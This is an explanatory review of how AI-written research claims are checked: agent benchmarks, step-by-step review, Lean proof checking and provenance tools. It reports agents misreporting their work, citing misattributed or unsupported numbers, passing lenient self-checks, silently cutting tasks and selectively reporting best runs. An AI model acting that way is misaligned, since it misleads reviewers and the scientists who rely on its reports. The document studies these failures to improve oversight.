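# Checking AI-Generated Scientific Claims by Debate and Empirical Testing

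## What AI-generated scientific claims are and how they go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research steps, such as coding, experiments and writing, with little human help. Most are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) counted 139 public software repositories for such systems and 101 papers about them by June 2026. An agent can turn a question into a finished paper, with code and data, in less than a day. Reading the paper is often not enough to decide whether to believe it, because a false claim in fluent prose with tidy plots looks much like a true one.

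### From a question to a paper

An agent, unlike a chatbot, chooses its own next action. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if the system rather than a person makes that choice within at least one stage of the research. By this definition, a scientist who prompts a model at every step is not using an agent.

Agents that cover all the stages go through them in roughly the order a human would. The agent reads earlier work and proposes a question. It designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, and fixes and reruns whatever crashes. Then it analyses the output, draws the plots and writes the manuscript. Some systems also review the draft and then revise it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which does all of this, including reviewing its own papers. One of its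 manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the bar was low because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

Later systems need less human direction or use far more agents. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave the agent only a general research area, described in a sentence or two, and let it formulate the question. All five reported runs produced a revised paper whose results others could recompute, with no human research input along the way. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) ran ten thousand agents together with the single goal of improving the pretraining of language models, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

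The papers that come out contain claims of different kinds, and a reader needs different things to check them:

- **A proof.** The claim is that a theorem follows from accepted premises, and all the evidence for it is on the page.
- **A computed number**, such as "the error on the test data was 3.2%". The sentence is true if the experiment it describes really produced that value, which a reader can learn only from the code and the records of the run.
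- **A causal or predictive claim about the world.** One lab in the society of ten thousand agents reported a way to reach the same model quality with about 30% less computing. For that to be true, the saving has to appear when other people try the method, and according to Asaria and colleagues the labs that tested it do not yet agree.
- **An overall conclusion**, such as "the method works" or "the effect does not exist". It rests on many claims of the other kinds, plus a judgment about what they add up to.

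AI agents can report correct numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks and write 936 studies. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the experiments were well designed. The agents' interpretations were much worse than their numbers. Among 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated a statistically non-significant finding as proof that no effect existed, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the messages a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

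### The judge and its errors

The judge is the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether a claim is correct, such as a journal referee or a small model that screens manuscripts before an editor sees them. In a false acceptance, the judge accepts a wrong claim, as when a referee approves a paper whose headline accuracy came from a different experiment. In a false rejection, the judge turns down a correct claim, as when a referee dismisses a valid proof because one step looks unfamiliar. Any measurement of a check has to cover both errors, because either is easy to avoid alone. For example, a judge who rejects everything never accepts a wrong claim but is useless.

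Ordinary peer review assumes that the referee could, with enough time, have done the work under review. When research agents do the work, that assumption weakens as they improve. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge supervise work by a stronger AI. For example, a chemist who cannot read an agent's simulation code might have a second AI model search it for faults, then rule only on the faults the second model reports.

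### The Into the Unknown benchmark

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents' papers hold up on research problems that nobody had yet solved. Such problems have no reference answer to grade against, so the researchers fixed the question and the standard in advance. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers that would deserve publication if done well, giving 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half were exploratory, with no single score for an agent to raise. For example, one was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

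The scientists also stated what a successful paper had to contain. The AI model Claude Opus 5 drafted these requirements as detailed task descriptions and lists of grading questions, and the scientists corrected the drafts with 112 edits. Nine agents, all at or near the frontier in August 2026, then each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions its own paper had to meet. The agents had internet access and no time limit. When one stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

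A paper had to satisfy three conditions. *Integrity* meant the work contained no fabrication or unverifiable claims; for example, every reported number traced back to a log. *Completeness* meant the agent had delivered the paper, code and records a grader needed. *Sufficiency* meant the work met the scientist's own standard of success. Under the main grading, a paper satisfied a condition only if it passed every question for that condition.

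No paper satisfied all three, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The 21 passes came from just three agents.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Questions on the scientist's requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
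| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity. None reached the scientist's standard. These results are partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. If a paper has to pass only 90% of the questions in a condition, GPT-6 Astra passes integrity on 13 papers and sufficiency on four, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each pass integrity on nine. The other six agents still pass integrity on none, so the strict rule doesn't explain their failures. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that figures like these go out of date quickly.

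Most of the integrity failures were of three types, and many papers had more than one. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the text described work the agent had never done. Smaller groups used held-out test data during development (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat (15). Only two papers presented a hard-coded result, a value typed into the program, as if the program had computed it. An integrity failure is not evidence of an intent to deceive, because a careless agent would also leave a paper that does not match its code.

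Lenient self-checks were part of the problem. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 runs and found such checks in 58. The agent took a narrow test as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to evaluate four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

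In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method missed a central target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, but wrote the paper anyway. In 21 runs, the agent cut down the task without permission. For any given agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

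The grader was GPT-6 Astra, the AI model that also came first as a contestant. It graded each paper four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. To check its verdicts, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by three of the agents and compared their comments with the grader's answers. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. The grading questions covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists named, and the grader agreed with the scientists on 83% of those. For scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

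That is decent support for the finding that no paper met the scientists' standard. It is weaker support for the integrity figures, since nobody asked the scientists to audit a paper against its logs. It also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra favours its own work, because GPT-6 Astra wrote none of the papers in the comparison. The choice of grader matters, because *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30. Even if twice as many papers passed across the whole benchmark, more than two thirds would still fail on integrity.

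### Why mathematics looks different

In the same autumn, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are wary of the rush to put all of mathematics into such languages, but they write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

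The 3 withdrawals out of 722 can't be fairly compared with 114 out of 135 as an error rate, because they count only the mistakes that came to light within a day, and because a follow-up paper in plasma physics can fail in many more ways than a proof can. The episode does show that an error is easier to trace when all the evidence is on the page. A wrong sign broke the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI could identify exactly which three to withdraw. By contrast, readers of Claude Fable 5's paper could not have found its four missing experiments without also checking the original plan, the launch script and the logs.

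How far to trust an AI's claim depends a good deal on how checkable the claim is, not only on how capable the model is. Ding and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. FunSearch, a system that made mathematical advances, keeps a program written by its language model only if an automatic evaluator has run and scored it. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, had no such evaluator, and its developers reported that GPT-4, judging its own output, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Physical experiments help, but someone still has to interpret the measurements correctly. Researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, announced dozens of new compounds, and other scientists later questioned how the compounds had been identified.

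How well a claim can be checked also depends on what the agent's developers release. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices) that a judge needs to repeat a run.

Most scientific claims have no automatic evaluator, so the judge has to rely on three other kinds of check. In step-by-step review, the judge splits a claim into smaller claims, rules on each separately and combines the verdicts. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides before the judge, and each earns a reward for winning. Empirical testing means rerunning the analysis or testing the claim on new data or in a new experiment.

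## Checking a claim one step at a time

Step-by-step review replaces one hard question, whether a claim is correct, with many easier ones. A referee who cannot assess a whole paper on battery chemistry may still be able to tell whether a table supports the sentence that cites it. If enough people or small AI models each answer one such question, an organiser can combine the answers into a verdict on the paper, even if no single reviewer understands all of it.

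### The procedure

The review works on a claim tree, which is a main claim with the subclaims and evidence that support it, arranged in levels. The main claim, or root, stands at the top. A step is the inference from the material on one level to the claim directly above it, for example from two measurements to the subclaim "the new electrode lasts longer". The review then runs as follows:

1. Someone who knows the material, or the research agent itself, builds the tree.
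2. An opponent adds rebuttals, meaning evidence against particular steps.
3. Each judge sees one step without the rest of the tree and gives a credence: a probability, from 0% to 100%, that the upper claim is true given what stands directly below it.
4. The organiser collects credences from several judges for each step and combines them into one number.
5. The claim passes only if that number is above a fixed threshold at every step. Under this weakest-link rule, one failed step is enough to reject the whole claim.

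If the combined credences are c₁, …, cₙ and the threshold is t, the rule accepts the claim exactly when min(c₁, …, cₙ) > t. Averaging the judges' credences lets three confident judges outvote the one who noticed the flaw, while using a low percentile gives doubters more weight. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the average is 25% but the 25th percentile is 17.5%.

Weak judges can, in principle, check strong work this way. If the evidence is sound and every step is valid, the root claim is true. A false root claim with sound evidence must therefore have at least one bad step below it, and the review succeeds if the judges of that step recognise the error. No judge has to read the whole argument or be able to produce it, and a longer argument needs more judges, but they don't have to be more capable.

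This reasoning holds exactly only for deductive steps, where the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. In most of science, the subclaims only make the claim more likely. The reasoning also assumes that someone can recognize a bad step without seeing anything else.

The weakest-link rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and their errors are independent across steps, a correct claim with four steps passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one with 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Splitting an argument into more steps makes each one easier to judge, but judges must also be much more reliable on each step to keep false rejections from rising.

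### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The idea comes from research on factored cognition, which Ought, a non-profit research lab, describes as breaking cognitive work into small pieces that are easier to check and automate. Much of the interest in it came from iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and that model becomes the assistant for the next round. The models should grow more capable with each round, although the person only handles small pieces.

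All of this depends on whether people can divide hard questions into pieces that make sense on their own. Step-by-step review requires the same ability, but uses it to check an answer rather than produce one.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested the procedure with human judges and reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a randomly chosen review in full and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true, with short quotes from the review as evidence. A second expert read the review and attached rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

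The judges never saw the review. Each tree came in three versions:

- **Depth 0** was the root claim alone, so judges could only guess.
- **Depth 1** added quotes for and against the root claim.
- **Depth 2** put subclaims between the root and the quotes, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree.

Ought built 51 trees, of which 49 had at least four judgments for every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these 49 trees and false in the other 25. The judges made 2,722 judgments in total, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

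The guesses at depth 0 confirmed that judges could not tell from the claims alone which were true. The median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when judges had to choose, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the review accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

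| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the review accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Ten of the eleven accepted claims were true, a precision of 0.91, so accepting a second false claim would have lowered precision to 0.83.

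Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which look like reasonable choices to make in advance, precision at depth 2 fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, recall was only 0.25 and accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

The best setting effectively gives the most sceptical judge of each step a veto. That probably worked because the judges were credulous and disagreed widely. Their average credence was above 50% on most steps, even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

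Ought looked for the causes of the errors under the 25th-percentile setting. It lists nine false acceptances, though its reported precision and accuracy for that setting imply eight. Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine, and an individual step was too complex in an overlapping set of eight.

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the whole world despite a ban in China. The tree offered four subclaims, here slightly shortened:

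1. The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge of the top step saw these four subclaims and the rebuttal quotes. The first three are about politics and the fourth is about excitement. None of them links the two, though it is easy to infer from reading them together that the politics caused the excitement. In the review itself, the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The root doesn't follow even if all four subclaims are true, but the judges accepted it. The second expert could not point out the gap, because a quote from a review can't show what the reviewer did not say.

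In that case, the step the judges saw at least contained the flaw. Another false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, rested on quotes calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which make the claim fairly likely when read alone. To rule it out, the judges would have needed other passages that the procedure hides from them, such as a mention that one character has finished college. These passages are scattered across the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

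Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees played a substantial part in eight of the twelve false rejections. In six, the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes warmly and at length, without any single sentence that could be quoted in a tree.

Ought proposed smaller steps, larger trees and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, but had not yet tried them. Ought also disclosed that its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the trees, and that they had instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

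The experiment gives modest evidence that people who see single steps can tell some good arguments from bad ones. Whether deeper trees work better than shallow ones matters more for checking long scientific arguments, but the experiment gives almost no evidence that they do. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is small, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

### Checking AI-written text against its sources

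AI models can now judge claims, so it is practical to check every sentence of a report. The usual method is to split the text into atomic claims, statements small enough to be right or wrong on their own, and look for each one in a source. For example, "The drug halved relapses in a trial of 200 patients" contains one claim about the effect and another about the size of the trial.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used such a check while building a test of whether AI models can recognise badly designed research. They needed proposals without results, so they had an AI model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. To check that the model had invented nothing, a program split each extract into atomic claims and searched the original paper for the passages most relevant to each one. A language model then judged whether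 those passages alone supported the claim. An extract passed if at least 70% of its claims had support.

This rule is much more lenient than the weakest-link rule. An extract with ten claims passes even if three have no support in the paper. That may be acceptable for assembling a large dataset, where small changes in wording do limited harm. It would be a poor way to decide whether to believe a research paper, because the main result could be one of the three unsupported claims.

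A source check also shows only whether the source contains the claim. A summary can match its paper and still describe an experiment that could not test the hypothesis. Ho and colleagues asked 12 AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, to judge whether research proposals were sound. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals that conference reviewers had rated unsound. When the researchers told the models to reject by default, that figure fell to 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals that the models recognised also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

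These models were judging whole proposals, so the result doesn't show how well they would judge single steps. But it suggests that replacing human judges with AI models will not by itself fix the credulity Ought observed.

To check a report that draws on many sources, someone first has to establish which source is meant to support which sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which AI systems that write literature reports had citation accuracy ranging from 40% to 80%. The paper attributes the errors to how these systems search. A system looking for support for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" retrieves papers that mention X and Y, and a paper that found no effect mentions them just as often as one that found a large effect.

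As a remedy, they propose that the agent store, with every key claim, a link to the exact evidence and a label for how the evidence relates to the claim, including whether it contradicts it. They would then grade a report on how many of its claims have such links, whether the links are correct, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work a reader needs to check it. These links would give the judge a ready-made claim tree, but they would not help much if the writer and the reviewer both relied on the same faulty evidence (a case of correlated evidence).

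### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strictest form of step-by-step review. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A reader can check any entry by looking at no more than two others. The weakest-link rule applies here with certainty in place of credences, so a single unjustified entry means that the sequence is not a proof.

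Lean, the language mentioned earlier in connection with OpenAI's manuscripts, automates this check. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's core, the kernel, as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. According to lecture notes from MIT, the kernel is the only part a user has to trust, and everything else, including any code written by an AI model, counts as "untrusted search". The kernel is a simple program that checks every step, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or whether anybody can follow it. No other method comes as close to letting a weak judge check strong work.

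A sign error is typical of what the kernel catches. If one line establishes −x and the next uses x, no rule of logic connects the two, and the file fails to compile. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify hypotheses. A mathematician at Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

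None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code, which fits the idea that manuscripts with code are safer. This is weak evidence, though, because all three share a single error. Most of the manuscripts had no code, so one random error would more likely than not have occurred among those.

A better illustration is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

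The work exposed many errors that human referees had missed. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and forgotten hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. According to Cook (2026) in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

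So a strict weakest-link review of the original articles would have rejected a true theorem. A failed step shows that an argument doesn't work as written, and it often makes sense to ask for a repair before concluding that the claim is false.

A successful check also has limits, mainly that the kernel verifies the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b and c solve this equation. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ, so the Lean statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

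That slip would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false version. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous. A similar problem can arise without any slip. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

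Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions the statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

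A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct either. An AI model that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument to get the file to compile. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers who want to learn why it holds may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

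The last worry is cheating. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from those meant to mislead, and Lean's developers list "unaligned AI" among the situations that need the strictest check. For that check, a person separately writes a trusted statement of the theorem. A tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement.

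Even this can fail. Until Lean (2026) fixed a bug in July, a malicious program could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, which is a good reason to run more than one checker.

For most scientific claims, a judge has no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel. Such a claim breaks down into supporting claims that rest on measurements instead of axioms, and no proof checker can verify that a reported number came from the experiment the paper describes.

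## Errors that checking each step does not catch

A paper can be wrong even when a careful judge would pass every step in its claim tree. Sometimes the tree leaves out important evidence, or the paper no longer matches the records of the work behind it. In other cases the evidence is complete, but the steps together do not support the conclusion, or a premise is false.

### Evidence and context missing from the tree

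A judge who checks a single step sees only the evidence that someone put in the tree. Suppose an agent trains a model 20 times and reports only the best run, which scores 84% against a baseline of 82%. The score is real, and the step from it to "the method beats the baseline" looks sound. The other 19 runs would change the verdict, but no step includes them. If the 20 scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve, the best will typically be almost two standard deviations above the average.

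Agents did something similar in InnovationEval, which tests whether they can improve AI methods. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection beyond what the task's rules allowed, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Omitting a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can do as much damage as omitting runs. According to *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a paper on what AI models lose when they discuss a set of facts, such an omission can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them.

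An account can also leave out the order of events. "The agent fixed its stopping rule" and "the agent looked at the test results" may both be true, but the result is much weaker evidence if the agent looked first. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automatic checkers detect this kind of distortion. An AI model split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then retold the events in a shuffled order, as if each had followed from the one before. The retellings contained no invented events, but they implied false causes.

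Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored the honest summary higher than the misleading one, so guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks one atomic fact at a time, reached 50.5% with GPT-4o mini. The same model reached 64.2% when it read both texts whole. GPT-4o mini is old, and current models would probably do better on whole texts. But a stronger model would not help FactScore much, because each fact it checks is true.

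An accurate quotation can also seem to support a false claim when read without the surrounding text, as with the "rich kids" line in the film reviews. In Ought's figures for this pattern, the false claim is more than 60% likely given only the quotation, but less than 10% given the full text.

The same happens with experiments. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes neural networks that an AI research system designed to solve the heat equation. The networks combined a coarse solution with finer corrections, and the system claimed that the coarse part was essential because disabling it made the results catastrophically worse. The results did get worse, but the "disabled" run had only skipped training the coarse part and left a random or frozen version of it in the output. The run had also changed how the corrections worked. The test therefore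 couldn't show what would happen without the coarse part, and a judge would have had to read the code to discover this flaw.

Sometimes the evidence against an agent's explanation is in its own data. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied coding agents making discoveries in simulations. In 4 of 20 episodes with the main model and 3 of 8 with other models, the agent reached a result that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. In a separate test, five agents received a partly misleading hint. All five rejected the false part after looking at the evidence, but one then used physics that its own data contradicted to defend its choice of what to measure. The samples are small, but they show how one judge can approve an explanation and another can approve the data even though the two conflict.

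### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In the Into the Unknown benchmark, 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the agents' working files, which came with the benchmark, to investigate whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers or taken them from the wrong place.

They first reanalysed all 540 judgments, which gave 2,376 combined verdicts on individual integrity questions, 469 of them failures. As Lee and colleagues had found, the failures were concentrated in mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The false claims were typically close to the truth, such as 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

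Two of the researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed. The sample deliberately over-represented numbers that were likely to be traceable, and correcting for this lowers the misattributed share to 81%.

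The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented either. An agent may have calculated a value without saving it, or quoted it from earlier literature.

The misattributed numbers followed a few patterns:

- One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for the new method, but the value came from the baseline.
- Another presented a standard deviation as if it were an average error.
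- Some papers gave the result of a single run as the average over several.
- A reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line in a log saying that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number catches few errors, because a misattributed number is in the files too. The search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first sample and 87% in the second. It also accepted 88% of the false values that the researchers made by slightly changing real ones, because large result files contain so many numbers that almost any value will match something.

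#### The provenance checker

Provenance is the record of which run, data and code produced a reported result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to establish it for each number, without using an AI model:

1. The program extracts the number and the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches only files that the experiments wrote, such as logs and result tables. It ignores the paper's own text and the code, since a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
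3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match the words in the paper. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set attached to the entry, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). For example, if C has four words, E has three and they share two, the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
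6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program found the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so it certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human labellers agreed with both decisions.

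The program certified 85 numbers, of which the labellers had traced 78 (92%) to the right source. On papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, the figure was 27 of 29. The labellers were on the research team but worked without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled.

The program certified only 23% of the numbers given as results, after correction for sampling. Labellers could trace most of the numbers it declined to certify (72% in the first sample and 57% in the second). The program often missed a traceable number because another entry, such as a log line, matched the wording better than the true source. Reporting several results in one sentence also lowers the score of each. Someone still has to check the numbers marked "not verified", because treating them all as false would wrongly reject more numbers than it would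 correctly catch.

Given the same evidence, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the program did (95%), but it also accepted more of the 53 unsupported ones (19, compared with 7). Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. It seems sensible to use the program to certify the numbers it can, and the AI model to sort the rest for human review.

Even a certified number can come from a badly designed experiment. The program confirms only that the experiment produced the number.

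#### A second AI judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the benchmark's instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Claude passed 7 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Random variation can't explain much of the disagreement between the two judges, because each was very consistent when it graded the same paper again. Repeated gradings by one model measure its consistency, but they all share any blind spots it has. The two judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. The second judge was most lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Nobody has had human experts settle the disagreements,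 so it is unknown which judge is more accurate.

The official judge may also have checked too few numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly for integrity, but the provenance program could certify only 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra's. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked only a few headline results and found them correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

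### Claim drift

A whole claim, like a number, can stop matching the work it is based on. Wang and colleagues define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim presented as supported and the sources, code or experiments meant to support it. A change of plan is not drift if the agent updates the method description and the conclusion to match.

In one case, an agent proposed a plug-in for an existing model, but during coding the plug-in became a separate model that replaced the existing one. The agent never compared the existing model with and without the plug-in, which was needed to test the original idea. A judge could find the proposal reasonable, see that the code ran and confirm that the score was real, but the score would measure the replacement model rather than the effect of the plug-in.

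Wang and colleagues' system made the same mistake while trying to improve Graph WaveNet, a model that forecasts traffic. The plan was to add corrections to the model's forecasts, but the first version replaced the model altogether. Its average error was 1.723, worse than Graph WaveNet's 1.588. That result did not show whether corrections help. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction, and the last one reduced the error to 1.556.

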